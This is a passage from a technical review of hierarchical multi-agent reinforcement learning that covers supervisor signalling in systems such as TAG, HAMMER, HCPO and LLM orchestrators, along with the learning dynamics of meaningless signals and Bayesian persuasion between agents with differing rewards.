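Paolo and colleagues conclude that greater depth improves both final performance and learning speed, but 3PPO differs from 2PPO in more than depth. The upper levels of 3PPO hold their signals for two or four worker steps, while the supervisor in 2PPO sends new ones at every step. Unlike 2PPO, 3PPO also trains with a tighter limit on each policy change, a small bonus for varied actions, and a threshold on how far an update may move the policy. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain. Timing is a strong candidate, since Ahilan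 and Dayan's feudal managers also depended on holding their messages for several steps.

3PPO-comm, the variant with learned upward messages, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into eight numbers and learns to rebuild the observation from them. The eight numbers are the message sent upward. In Balance, 3PPO-comm earned clearly more than the baselines, but in Simple Spread it did worse than the versions that copy observations upward. The autoencoder keeps whatever helps rebuild the observation, whether or not the supervisor needs it. A small difference in distance may decide which of two robots should take a landmark, but losing it barely raises the rebuilding error. Paolo and colleagues suggest tying the messages to performance but leave this to future work.

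In all these systems, supervisors receive the sum of the rewards below them. The workers in Balance all earn the same reward r, so each middle supervisor earns 2r and the top agent 4r, and whatever raises one agent's reward raises everyone's. The agents' rewards in Simple Spread are nearly as well aligned, because the agents succeed by covering the landmarks together. The experiments test whether signals help agents coordinate when their rewards already agree. They include no case in which a supervisor would gain by steering a worker against the worker's own reward. The results suggest that workers respond to the signals, since particular signals tend to accompany particular moves.

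TAG appears to be an unreviewed preprint. Paolo and colleagues last revised it on 5 March 2025, and its public record names no journal or conference. The publication list of EURECOM, a research institute where one of them works, also gives only the preprint. *Reinforcement Networks*, a December 2025 preprint, cites TAG as under review at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Links that skip a level

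The top agent in TAG can reach a worker only through a middle supervisor. Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues drop this restriction and allow any arrangement of one-way links without loops, so an agent can take signals from several superiors on different levels. To keep LevelEnv's interface, they fill each skipped level with a dummy node that copies signals downward and messages and rewards upward. They also separate the function that sends rewards upward from the one that sends messages, so a builder can design or train each separately.

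Their main test system, bridged-3PPO, adds a direct link from the top agent to each worker in the three-level tree, so each worker receives two signals and the top agent sends six. In Simple Spread, every hierarchy did much better than independent PPO. The bridged version dipped early in training and then levelled off sooner than plain 3PPO. On a discrete version of Balance, however, independent PPO ended above 3PPO. The bridged version reached the same level as independent PPO in about two thirds of the steps, with smoother learning curves than 3PPO. A bridged variant that used 12-number autoencoder messages kept that final performance.

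The result for independent PPO is hard to reconcile with TAG's, where independent PPO eventually matched the two-level systems and deeper systems outperformed both. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Paolo and colleagues | Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2 million | 4 million |
| Reward sent upward | sum | average |
| Worker steps per middle-level decision | 2 | 2 |
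| Worker steps per top-level decision | 4 | 2 |

The simplest possible explanation is training length. Paolo and colleagues found that independent PPO needed more training than the hierarchies, so it may still have been improving when they stopped at 2 million steps. Its settings could matter as much. Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues gave independent PPO a learning rate of 0.00025, a quarter of the rate for 3PPO. TAG's appendix lists settings for the hierarchies but not for the baselines.

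Averaging the rewards probably matters less. For a supervisor with a fixed number of subordinates, the average is the sum multiplied by a constant, so the same policies are best. Both studies also normalise advantages during training, which removes most of the effect of reward scale on the policy. The top agent could react faster in the study where 3PPO did worse, so the difference in timing should have had the opposite effect. Discrete moves are not a difference between the studies, since TAG's workers also chose among nine discrete actions in Balance.

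Another explanation, from Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, is that too much hierarchical abstraction may restrict the fine corrections that balancing needs. But the design doesn't rule out those corrections, because a worker in 3PPO has the same environment readings as an independent PPO agent and acts just as often. If it ignored the supervisor's signal, it would be an independent PPO agent. The workers could therefore have matched the independent agents' better performance, but they didn't learn to do so in training. Perhaps they lost time adapting to signals whose meaning kept changing while the supervisors learned. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains open.

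### Choosing depth, links and timing

Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that the number of levels and of agents per level is still chosen by trial and error. Designers can do some of the arithmetic in advance.

Adding levels to the hierarchy reduces the number of options each supervisor chooses from. A supervisor that sends one of k signal values to each of b subordinates has kᵇ options. With five values and 16 workers, a single supervisor would have 5¹⁶ options, about 150 billion. A tree with two subordinates per supervisor needs 15 supervisors on four levels, each with 25 options.

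An alternative to adding levels is for the policy network to choose each subordinate's signal separately, which takes only 5 × 16 = 80 output numbers for all 16 workers. This sacrifices some coordination. Suppose the supervisor should send exactly one of two robots, picked at random, into an aisle. It can do this easily by choosing from a list of signal combinations, but two separate random choices will sometimes send both robots or neither, unless they share a random number.

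Each level also limits the information that reaches the workers. A signal with five values carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so a worker in 3PPO receives at most 2.3 bits every two steps from the two levels above it combined. A direct link from the top gives the worker a second channel, which may be part of why the bridges helped. The link also makes the top agent's choice much harder, because five possible signals for each of its six subordinates give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

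Holding a signal longer gives the subordinate time to act on it and makes its effect easier to see in the rewards, but the signal goes out of date. A builder can use the task to set an upper limit on the holding time. If the warehouse robot commits to a route within two seconds of reaching the junction, a signal that may be four seconds old will miss some pallets. Holding signals longer also gives the supervisor fewer decisions to learn from. In 2 million worker steps, the top agent of 3PPO makes 500,000 decisions. If each agent fills its own buffer of 2,048 decisions before it updates, the workers update about 976 times and the top agent about 244 times.

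When a supervisor acts less often than its subordinates, the software also needs a rule for combining the rewards and messages from the steps in between. Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues suggest adding up the rewards and averaging the messages. Averaging suits readings that change slowly, but it can hide a brief event the supervisor should know about. In the warehouse, averaging "pallet in the aisle" with "aisle clear" would give a value halfway between the two.

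The evidence that deeper hierarchies help is thin, so a builder would do well to start with two levels and separate outputs for each subordinate. A third level is worth adding if it outperforms this two-level system with the same timing and training settings. Neither study made that comparison.

### One supervisor with a view of everything

In *HAMMER*, Gupta, Srinivasaraghavan and colleagues (2021) found that even a two-level design with a single supervisor can improve on independent learning. Their central agent receives everything that several simple learners observe and sends each learner a private message at every step. The learners can't communicate with one another, and they are free to use or ignore the messages. The motivating example is again a warehouse full of small robots.

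The first task was cooperative navigation, essentially Simple Spread with three agents, three landmarks and 25-step episodes. The central agent received 3 × 18 = 54 numbers and sent each learner a one-number message. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of training the messages, running five trials of 500,000 episodes for each.

In the first version, the central agent used PPO and earned the same reward as the learner that received its message. This version is the closest to TAG, and it did only slightly better than learners with no messages. Gupta and colleagues think rewards give the central agent misleading feedback. If a learner misreads a useful message and does badly, the central agent's reward also falls. With a team reward, one useless message can lower the reward for all the useful ones.

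The second version connects the networks directly. Training the learner's network involves calculating how its inputs should change to improve the result, and this calculation continues back through the message into the central agent's network. It gives the direction in which to change each message, so the central agent doesn't have to try alternatives. This version did much better than the first, but the third did best. The third version adds noise to each message and then squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, which pushes the central agent towards messages close to 0 or 1.

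This improvement has two drawbacks for observation steering. Training the supervisor requires access to the subordinate network's internals, which TAG doesn't need. The training also makes the messages serve the subordinate's own objective, so a supervisor with a different aim couldn't use the method in this form.

Two comparisons show that the content of the messages mattered. Learners with random messages did slightly worse than learners with none. Learners that received all 54 numbers did far worse, although those numbers included everything the central agent observed. A single well-chosen number was easier to learn from than the full set of observations. In a harder version of the task, where the learners couldn't see one another, the messages again improved performance substantially. This time the second version beat the third, perhaps because the learners depended more on the messages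 and needed finer detail in them.

In the second task, three two-legged walkers carry a long package over rough ground. Each walker observes 32 numbers and sets four joint torques. It earns 1 point per step and loses 100 if it falls or the package drops. Over five trials of 35,000 episodes, the third version did considerably better than walkers without messages. Each walker had its own reward here, but the central agent still learned to help each walker earn it, so this task doesn't test conflicting interests either.

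### Orchestrators and sub-agents built from language models

Recent systems give the supervisor's role to a language model, usually called an orchestrator, which divides up a task and passes the parts to other language models, its sub-agents. A sub-agent observes the text and images in its context, so anything the orchestrator writes there changes its observation. These messages usually read like orders, but whether they work as orders depends on the reward the sub-agent receives for following them.

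The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* distinguishes three ways to train such hierarchies. The first, which is the most common and takes the fewest resources, trains only the orchestrator and freezes the sub-agents. The orchestrator can then bring out only behaviour the sub-agents are already capable of, although for a language model that range is enormous. The second and third train both levels. The second uses a shared baseline for judging success, which is unstable without careful normalisation. The third uses a separate advantage signal for each agent, which takes the most engineering.

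*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains both levels to answer questions by web search. A main agent breaks the question into subtasks and delegates them to a sub-agent with search and browsing tools. The sub-agent's reward consists of 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.4 for the correctness of the main agent's final answer, and 0.5 for how well it carried out the subtask, as judged by another language model. The same work would earn a different score on that last part if the main agent had sent a different subtask, so the main agent is setting the sub-agent's goals. Hong and colleagues argue that too much weight on the final answer punishes a sub-agent for the main agent's mistakes, while too much weight on the subtask rewards work that doesn't help the answer.

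On three benchmarks of web research, training both agents consistently beat training only the main agent. It also earned the highest rewards during training, while a single agent that did everything earned the lowest. The full system used 64 processors and the single agent used 32, so the two weren't compared at equal computing power. Hong and colleagues also didn't test a version without the reward for subtasks, which would have shown whether the sub-agent would follow the main agent's instructions if it were rewarded only for the answer.

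*JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) comes closer to observation steering. One model, the decomposer, reads the task and the first screenshot of a website and writes a list of subtasks. A second model, the actor, has this list in its context while it clicks and types. Both learn only from whether the whole task succeeded. The actor gets no reward for completing a subtask, so the list acts as a signal even though it is worded as instructions.

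The actor learned what the list means before reinforcement learning, by imitating recorded sessions. Each session came with a list of subtasks that a stronger model had written after seeing what happened, so following the list helped the actor predict the recorded actions. A builder can use the same method to give signals an initial meaning without rewarding compliance.

For each training task, the decomposer writes three lists, and the actor attempts the task seven times with each. Suppose the lists lead to 5, 2 and 2 successes. The average success rate is 3/7, so the first list has an advantage of 5/7 − 3/7 = 2/7, and the others have 2/7 − 3/7 = −1/7 each. Training therefore makes the first list more likely and the others less likely. Each of the actor's attempts is compared only with other attempts under the same list, so the actor gets no credit for receiving a good list. A success with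 the first list has an advantage of 1 − 5/7 = 2/7, while a success with the second has 1 − 2/7 = 5/7.

The resulting pair of models solved 37.2 percent of 154 test tasks, while a larger single model trained on the same tasks solved 24.0 percent. Comparisons within the system show much smaller differences.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Decomposer and actor trained together | 37.2% |
| Actor trained, decomposer frozen | 33.4% |
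| Actor trained without any subtasks, 7 attempts per task | 35.2% |
| Actor trained without any subtasks, 21 attempts per task | 34.9% |
| Both models after imitation only | 35.1% |

The gap between joint training and a frozen decomposer is about six tasks. Mondal and Wang caution that run-to-run variation matters for differences of this size. The scores average four test runs of each trained system, so they don't measure variation between training runs. An actor with no subtasks came within two points of the full system, so the results are weak evidence that the signals helped. One possible reason for the small gain is that the decomposer writes its list once, before the first click, and can't revise it during the 15 steps that follow.

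*AOrchestra* (2026) gives its orchestrator wider powers. The orchestrator creates a sub-agent for each subtask by choosing its instruction, context, tools and model, and can learn from experience to choose better. Choosing the context is observation steering, mostly by revealing and withholding information. Choosing the tools limits the sub-agent's available actions, and choosing the model replaces its policy. The orchestrator has less need for a sub-agent that responds well to signals because it can pick a different one.

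## Training supervisor and subordinates together

A supervisor and its subordinates can fail to learn to work together even when they all receive the same reward, because each level's learning changes the reward the other gets for its choices. Signals also have no meaning at the start of training, so the supervisor gains nothing by sending one rather than another, and the subordinates gain nothing by reacting.

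### When the other level keeps changing

Suppose the warehouse supervisor sends σ = 1 because there is a pallet in the aisle. Early in training, the robot takes the corridor only one time in ten after this signal, so the trip lasts 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 38 seconds on average. Later, the robot takes the corridor nine times in ten, and the same signal in the same situation leads to an average trip of 22 seconds. A supervisor that learns from an equal mix of old and new trips will estimate 30 seconds, which is wrong for both versions of the robot.

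*Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2022) describes another problem for a supervisor (the "leader") that can't see what its subordinate (the "follower") did. After a low reward, the leader can't tell whether its own choice was bad or the follower responded badly to a good one. If the leader stops making that choice too soon, the follower never gets the practice it needs to respond well.

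The subordinate robot faces the same difficulty when the supervisor changes its scheme. In TAG's two-level systems on Simple Spread, Paolo and colleagues found that the pairing between signals and a worker's moves usually stayed the same over many episodes but changed during training.

### Before a signal means anything

A very small game shows why signals can stay meaningless. There are two equally likely states, and only the supervisor sees which one holds. It sends one of two signals, and the subordinate then picks one of two actions. Both earn 1 if the action matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. Let the signal match the state with probability 1/2 + ε, and let the action match the signal with probability 1/2 + δ. The action matches the state if both matches hold or both fail, so

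P(success) = (1/2 + ε)(1/2 + δ) + (1/2 − ε)(1/2 − δ) = 1/2 + 2εδ

They succeed every time with ε = δ = 1/2, and also with ε = δ = −1/2, where both use the code in reverse.

A learner that follows the gradient changes its parameter in proportion to how fast success rises with that parameter. This rate is 2δ for the supervisor and 2ε for the subordinate, so both rates are zero at ε = δ = 0. This point is the ignored-signal equilibrium, where the signals carry no information, the subordinate disregards them, and neither side can gain by changing alone.

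The equilibrium at ε = δ = 0 is a saddle point. Success rises to 1/2 + 2x² if ε and δ both move to x, falls to 1/2 − 2x² if one moves to x and the other to −x, and stays at 1/2 if only one moves. Success therefore improves only if both sides change together in the same direction, and the gradient is almost zero near the equilibrium.

| ε and δ | Success rate | Gradient for each side | Trials needed to detect the gradient |
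|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.500002 | 0.002 | about 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5002 | 0.02 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.2 | about 100 |

The last column gives the number of trials after which the gradient is twice the standard error of its estimate. That error is about 1/√n after n trials, because a single trial gives an estimate of roughly +1 or −1. A PPO buffer of 2,048 steps, the size used in TAG, gives an error of 0.022. With ε and δ at 0.01, the estimate from one buffer would have the wrong sign nearly one time in five.

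With exact gradients and a step size of 0.01, each update would multiply ε and δ by 1.02, so they would grow from 0.01 to 0.5 in only about 200 updates. Noise also helps a little, because it pushes the learners off the point where both gradients are zero. The stall in this game is therefore temporary unless something keeps pulling both ε and δ back towards zero.

The entropy bonus used in many training algorithms does pull them back. It is a small reward τ × H for keeping the policy random, where H is the policy's entropy. Near zero, this bonus falls by 2τε² for the supervisor and 2τδ² for the subordinate. If both move to x, they gain 2x² in success and lose 4τx² in bonus, so moving raises the total only when τ is below 1/2. If a match is worth R instead of 1, the limit is R/2. With τ = 0.01, the bonus therefore holds the signals at zero whenever a match is worth less than 0.02, measured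 after any reward scaling the algorithm applies. This is a risk for a signal that matters only occasionally in a long task.

### A harder case in the warehouse

The two-state game is unusually kind because the subordinate loses nothing by reacting to a nearly useless signal. The warehouse robot does lose. It should take the corridor only if the chance of a pallet is above one third, and without a signal that chance is one quarter. Let the signal again be right with probability 1/2 + ε, whether or not there is a pallet. After σ = 1, the chance of a pallet is

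p = (1/2 + ε) / (2 − 2ε)

and this exceeds one third only if ε is above 0.1. So the signal has to be right more than 60 percent of the time before the robot gains anything by using it. At ε = 0.01, the aisle takes 17.7 seconds on average after σ = 1 and the corridor takes 20. The robot's own reward teaches it to take the aisle whatever the supervisor sends. Once it does so, trips last equally long under every signal, and the supervisor has no gradient to follow either.

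Steering begins if the supervisor's signals become accurate enough while the robot still tries both routes. If the robot settles on the aisle first, steering may never start, because only random drift can then move ε past 0.1, and the robot must also be exploring when that happens. The listeners trained with DDPG in Ahilan and Dayan's experiments mostly did little better than if they had headed for the middle of the landmarks, and they may have become stuck in a similar way.

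### Keeping experience up to date

The simplest way to avoid learning from outdated experience is to discard it. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from each batch of data once it is complete and then discard it, so they need new data for every round of training. Paolo and colleagues chose them for TAG because they have no replay buffer, the store of old experience from which off-policy algorithms keep learning.

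On-policy data can also be partly out of date. In TAG's 3PPO system, each worker updates about four times while the slower top agent fills one buffer. The top agent therefore learns from data collected with its own current policy but with several versions of each worker.

Off-policy methods keep old experience and try to correct it. A well-known correction comes from HIRO (Nachum, Gu, Lee and Levine, 2018), an algorithm for a single agent with a higher and a lower level. When the higher level learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the stored goal with one that would make the recorded actions most likely under the lower level's current policy. The same idea works for signals. Suppose an old record contains a pallet, σ = 1, a drive into the aisle and a trip of 40 seconds. If the robot now takes the aisle rather than the corridor with probability 0.1 after σ = 1 and 0.8 after σ = 0, the correction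 changes the stored signal to 0, so that the record matches what the robot would probably do now.

This correction can't help at the ignored-signal equilibrium. If the subordinate acts the same way under every signal, all signals explain the recorded action equally well, so there is no basis for choosing among them. The correction can fix experience only when the subordinate's actions already depend on the signal.

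*Hierarchical Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Abstraction* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) changes how a team stores and samples its experience. Each agent has a higher level that sets goals and a lower level that pursues them. A goal that lasts for 15 steps would normally produce only one record for the higher level. Tang and colleagues add a record for each step along the way, running from that step to the end of the goal, for a total of up to 15. They also store the agents' experiences side by side and sample those from the same moment together, which makes the agents' updates more consistent. The records can still be outdated, but the agents no longer learn from unrelated periods of the team's history.

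Tang and colleagues tested the architecture on grid worlds in which two agents pick up cans and drop them into bins. Agents without a hierarchy hardly ever earned a positive reward, while the hierarchical agents came close to the best possible result in at least two of the three tasks. The comparison is better evidence of the effect of goals than of replay, because the lower levels earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 otherwise, and the agents without a hierarchy had no such reward.

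*Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel and Meeß, 2026) describes a more recent off-policy method that keeps the stored observations but replaces the stored actions with new ones drawn from the agents' current policies. It updates the agents one at a time in random order, and each update accounts for the latest policies of the others. The hierarchy consists of critics, networks that estimate value during training for either one agent or a group, and the agents do not send signals to each other.

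The same technique could work for a supervisor. For each stored situation, it would compute what the current subordinate would do after each signal and then estimate the result. This requires access to the subordinate's current policy and a critic that can evaluate actions no agent took at the time. HIRO's correction also requires access to the policy, so neither method works for a builder who doesn't have that access.

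### Letting one level learn at a time

A builder can also slow one level down instead of repairing the data. If the supervisor changes slowly, its subordinate faces an almost fixed scheme and has time to learn the best response. Suppose that in the two-state game, ε stays near 0.01 while the subordinate learns. The subordinate's best response is to copy the signal every time, so δ rises to 1/2. Success is still only 0.51, but the supervisor's gradient is now 1 instead of 0.02, so the supervisor can quickly learn to send accurate signals.

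In the warehouse the same choice does harm, because a slow supervisor with ε below 0.1 gives the robot time to learn, correctly, that the signal isn't worth using. The supervisor should instead learn first, while the robot still acts almost at random. If the robot happens to choose the corridor 51 percent of the time after σ = 1 and 49 percent after σ = 0, the supervisor has a slight reason to send σ = 1 when there is a pallet. But the effect is only 0.4 seconds on trips that last either 20 or 40 seconds, so the supervisor would need around 10,000 trips with a pallet to detect it.

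A supervisor can act slowly and still learn quickly. It may hold each signal for four steps, then change its signaling scheme a great deal at its next update. The important factor is how far one level's policy moves while the other level gathers data, which a builder controls through learning rates, the number of updates and limits on the size of each update.

Completely freezing one level makes the other level's problem stationary, except for changes caused by agents learning alongside each other on that level. It also lets the builder choose a good starting point. The warehouse builder could write the first scheme by hand, with σ = 1 whenever the camera shows a pallet, and train only the robot until it responds. The supervisor can then learn freely, because the robot already reacts to the supervisor's signals. This initially gives up some of the promised generality, since somebody has to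 know what is worth signalling. Mondal and Wang's actor began similarly, by imitating sessions in which following the list of subtasks helped.

Training one level at a time while the other is frozen cannot escape the equilibrium in which subordinates ignore the supervisor's signals, because at an equilibrium neither level can improve while the other stays fixed. Hierarchies of language models with frozen sub-agents avoid this problem because the sub-agents understand the orchestrator's messages before training begins.

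### Training the signal directly

A supervisor that learns from rewards has to try different signals and compare the results. Foerster, Assael, de Freitas and Whiteson avoided this in 2016 with DIAL, short for differentiable inter-agent learning. During training, the sender passes the receiver a continuous number with some noise added, and the gradient flows from the receiver's network back into the sender's, as in HAMMER's better versions. After training, the sender rounds the number to a discrete message. In their experiments, agents trained this way learned faster than agents that learned their messages from rewards.

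DIAL removes much of the noise from the supervisor's learning but not the flat region, because the gradient that reaches the supervisor is proportional to the receiver's sensitivity to the message. In the two-state game, the gradient is still 2δ, which is zero at δ = 0, but estimating it no longer takes thousands of trials. In practice, a new network with random weights responds at least slightly to every input, so the supervisor usually starts with a nonzero gradient.

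Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues took another approach in 2019, in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They added two terms to the training objective, one for the sender and one for the receiver, and each agent could go on training by itself. The sender's term rewards informative messages. It grows with the mutual information between the message and what the sender has observed,

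I(σ; s) = H(σ) − H(σ|s)

The sender's term is high if the sender uses all its signals over time but is predictable in any one situation. The receiver's term rewards a difference between the receiver's policy with the message and its policy without it, which is close to rewarding responsiveness directly.

In the two-state game, the mutual information is about 2ε² when ε is near zero. Rewarding it makes ε grow from any small starting value, whether or not the subordinate responds to the signal, and the supervisor can compute it from its own policy without waiting for rewards. The entropy bonus on the supervisor has exactly the opposite effect here, so a builder who uses both should make the signalling term stronger. The receiver's term has an even stronger effect. The two policies differ by 2|δ| when summed over both actions, so the push away from zero doesn't weaken as δ shrinks.

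The signalling term could break the deadlock in the warehouse, because it can take ε past 0.1 without the robot's help. But it rewards information about anything the supervisor observes, so a supervisor with two signals could earn nearly the full bonus by reporting whether the lights are on. The listening term similarly rewards a robot for reacting to signals that have nothing to do with pallets, and these reactions take time. Eccles and colleagues nevertheless found that agents with the two terms did better than agents without them, in both a one-step task and a longer one.

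Adding a listening term also fits the definition of observation steering only loosely, because training then rewards the subordinate for letting the signal influence it, even though the environment's reward is unchanged. A builder who wants the subordinate to end up acting only on its own reward should reduce the term to zero before training ends and check whether the subordinate still responds to the signal.

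Current systems mostly combine these ideas. TAG relies on on-policy learning, and newer sequential methods update one agent at a time in each training round, limiting how much each agent's policy can change. These methods also have the most explicit guarantee.

### A guarantee that learning never goes backwards

*HCPO* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trains a supervisor, called a conductor, that sees the full state and broadcasts one of K instructions (typically K = 10) to all agents. The agents' shared reward doesn't depend on the instruction, so the instruction is a signal in the sense used here. In each round, the conductor updates first, and then the agents update in random order, each taking account of the agents that updated before it.

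Every update maximises an estimated gain minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. In simplified form, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected return J satisfies

J(new) ≥ J(old) + [G_φ − C·D(φ)] + Σᵢ [Gᵢ − C·D(πᵢ)]

Here G_φ is the estimated gain from the conductor's new scheme and Gᵢ the gain from agent i's new policy. D is the maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence over all states, which measures how much a policy has changed. Leaving the scheme and policies unchanged gives zero gain and zero penalty, so the best available update can't score below zero. The return therefore never falls from one round to the next.

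In the same step of the proof, *HCPO* (2025), the preprint version with the full proof, derives the final inequality by comparing each update with making no change, so the guarantee holds even if the system never improves. At the ignored-signal equilibrium, every instruction leads to the same return, so the conductor has nothing to gain by changing its instructions. In the two-state game, the guarantee would hold in every round while the team kept succeeding half the time. Guarantees of this kind also aren't specific to hierarchies, since *Order Matters* (2023) derives bounds on monotonic improvement for ordinary MAPPO, which has no supervisor.

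The theorem also assumes exact gains, exact maximisation and that every agent's policy can depend on the full state, conditions that a running system doesn't meet. The constant C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. With γ = 0.95, the value in most of the StarCraft experiments, C is 1,520 times the largest advantage, and so large a penalty would permit only tiny steps. The program instead estimates its gains from samples, gives the agents only their local observations, and replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average change. In StarCraft that limit was 0.01 for the conductor and 0.06 for the agents, so the supervisor was restricted to smaller steps than the agents. In the other two sets of tasks it was 0.01 for the conductor and 0.005 for the agents, so the supervisor was allowed larger steps.

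In tests on five StarCraft battle maps with five random seeds each, HCPO won 97.8 percent of games on average. The sequential method from *Order Matters*, which has no conductor, won 95.0 percent, and an older sequential method won 89.1 percent. HCPO's 2.8-point lead over the *Order Matters* method is slightly smaller than that method's average standard deviation across seeds, 3.3 points. In a separate comparison that is more informative about the signals, removing the conductor or replacing it with one that sent random instructions lowered the results.

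But these signals may have helped by improving exploration and coordination during training, rather than by giving agents information they lacked, such as the presence of a pallet a robot can't see. After training, the supervisor no longer takes part. Each agent instead has its own local conductor, which imitates the central one using only what that agent observes. An agent can't learn anything new about the environment from a signal computed from its own observations, yet the local conductors did about as well as the central one.

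### Bounds on the cost of learning

A guarantee that the return never falls doesn't limit how long learning takes. Kao and colleagues do prove such a limit, for a simpler problem. In every round, the leader picks one of A actions, the follower sees it and picks one of B actions, and both receive the same noisy reward. The leader never sees the follower's action. Their regret is the total reward they lose compared with playing the best pair of actions from the start. After T rounds, with high probability, it is at most of order

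√(A·B·T·log T)

Apart from the logarithm, this is as good as a single learner could do if it controlled both agents. With 5 leader actions and 9 follower actions, the average loss per round after T rounds is of order √(45/T). Ignoring constants and the logarithm, that is about 0.07 after 10,000 rounds and 0.007 after a million.

The follower can use any standard algorithm that learns a good response to each leader action at a known rate. The leader uses a standard method that adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, but the bonus has to be about √B times the usual size. The larger bonus keeps the leader returning to an action long enough for the follower to find the right response. The leader needs to know how fast the follower learns, but not how its algorithm works.

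For tasks with many steps and S states, Kao and colleagues prove a bound of order √(H⁷S²ABT), where H is the number of steps per episode and T is now the number of episodes. The follower works out the best plan for both agents and plays its own part in it, even if the leader does something else. Both agents see the state, so the leader has no private information to pass on. The bound therefore covers the first difficulty in joint training, that each agent's learning disturbs the other's, but not the problem of giving a signal its meaning. *HCPO*'s theorem doesn't cover that problem either, because its agents also see the full state.

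Results on two-timescale learning, in which one learner takes much smaller steps than the other, come closer to a slow supervisor with a fast subordinate. *A Two-Timescale Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, Wai, Wang and Yang), for example, assumes that the fast learner's problem is strongly convex, which gives it exactly one best response to each choice by the slow learner. The two-state game breaks this assumption at the worst point, ε = 0, where every response is equally good. The subordinate should always copy the signal if ε is slightly above zero and always do the opposite if it is slightly below.

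An entropy bonus for the subordinate removes the jump in its best response. With τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the subordinate's unique best response is to copy the signal 88 percent of the time, and this percentage changes smoothly with ε. But when the supervisor's problem isn't convex, convergence results generally guarantee only that learning approaches a point where the gradient is zero, and the equilibrium in which the subordinate ignores the signal is such a point.

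Deeper hierarchies make the known bounds much worse. With D levels and A actions at each, Kao and colleagues' bound for repeated one-step decisions grows with √(Aᴰ), which they consider unavoidable because the agents have Aᴰ combinations of actions to explore. With five actions per level, adding a third level requires about five times as many rounds to reach the same average loss. Even this bound assumes that each agent sees the choices of everyone above it, while a TAG worker sees only the signal from its immediate supervisor. TAG has no convergence proof, so anyone who builds a deep hierarchy with it has to measure whether the signals have come to mean anything.

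## When a subordinate has interests of its own

A supervisor and a subordinate may agree on what every signal means and still have different rewards. Suppose the warehouse supervisor earns 1 point whenever the robot takes the corridor, because that keeps the aisle free for other traffic, while the robot's reward still depends only on its own time. If the supervisor signals honestly, the robot takes the corridor on one trip in four. If it sends σ = 1 on every trip, a robot that keeps learning eventually ignores the signal and always takes the aisle. The supervisor can earn more than in either case by signaling honestly when the aisle is blocked and also sending σ = 1 on some trips when it is clear, as long as the signal is still worth following.

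### Persuasion and the obedience constraint

Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in 2011 how to find the best scheme of this kind, under the name Bayesian persuasion. In the version that Lin and colleagues use, the supervisor will see the state s, while the subordinate knows only the probability P(s) of each state. The supervisor first chooses and announces a signalling scheme. The state is then drawn at random from P(s), and the supervisor sends a signal according to the scheme. The subordinate works out the probability of each state given that signal and takes the action that is best for itself. The signal affects both sides' payoffs only through this action.

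The supervisor never needs more signals than the subordinate has actions. If two signals lead to the same action, the supervisor can merge them. The action was best after each signal separately, so it is still best when the subordinate can't tell them apart. Each remaining signal then amounts to a recommendation. Let φ(a|s) be the probability of recommending action a in state s, and r_sub(s,a) the subordinate's payoff. The obedience constraint is

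Σ_s P(s) φ(a|s) [ r_sub(s,a) − r_sub(s,a′) ] ≥ 0 for all actions a and a′

Dividing the left side by the total probability of recommending a gives the average advantage of a over a′, given the recommendation. The constraint therefore requires that the subordinate never expects to gain by taking another action. The supervisor's expected payoff and the constraints are both linear in φ, so a standard linear programming solver can find the best scheme. The payoff from that scheme is the Stackelberg value, U*.

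### The recommendation letter

In a classic example, a professor writes letters for students and an employer decides whom to hire. One third of the candidates are strong, and only the professor knows which. The employer earns 1 for hiring a strong candidate, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and gets 0 for hiring nobody. The professor earns 1 for every hire.

Without letters, hiring everyone would bring the employer 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 per candidate, so it hires nobody, and both it and the professor get 0. If the professor reports honestly, the employer hires exactly the strong candidates, and both get 1/3 per candidate.

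Now suppose the professor recommends every strong candidate and a fraction x of the weak ones. The obedience constraint for "hire" is

(1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × x × (−1) ≥ 0

so x can be at most 1/2. At that limit the professor recommends two thirds of all candidates and earns 2/3. Half of the recommended candidates are weak, so the employer breaks even and earns 0.

No other scheme gives the professor a higher payoff. The employer hires only when the probability that a candidate is strong is at least one half, and this probability must average one third over all letters. The employer can therefore hire at most two thirds of the candidates, so U* = 2/3.

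The same argument limits the supervisor in the warehouse. The robot switches to the corridor when the chance of a pallet reaches one third, and that chance averages one quarter, so the supervisor can get it to use the corridor on at most three quarters of trips. It does this by sending σ = 1 on every trip with a pallet and on two thirds of the trips without one. The robot then averages 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 = 17.5 seconds, the same as with no supervisor.

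So a supervisor can have a large influence without giving any commands. It gets the robot into the corridor three times as often as honest signals would, though not 100 percent of the time, as direct control would. But all the gains go to the supervisor. The robot keeps its policy, its reward and its freedom to ignore the signal, yet misses out on the 5 seconds per trip that honest signals would have saved it. Its only protection is that it can ignore the signals, so on average it can't do worse than it would without them. Even this holds only if the subordinate knows the scheme and responds optimally, so one that is still learning may do worse for a time.

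### Why the supervisor has to commit

Once the employer hires everyone with a letter, the professor would gain by recommending the rest of the weak candidates. An employer that expects this ignores the letters, and both sides get 0. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Cheap talk conveys no information here because the professor wants every candidate hired, strong or weak, and would always send whichever letter leads to more hires. If the two sides' interests were closer, it could convey some information.

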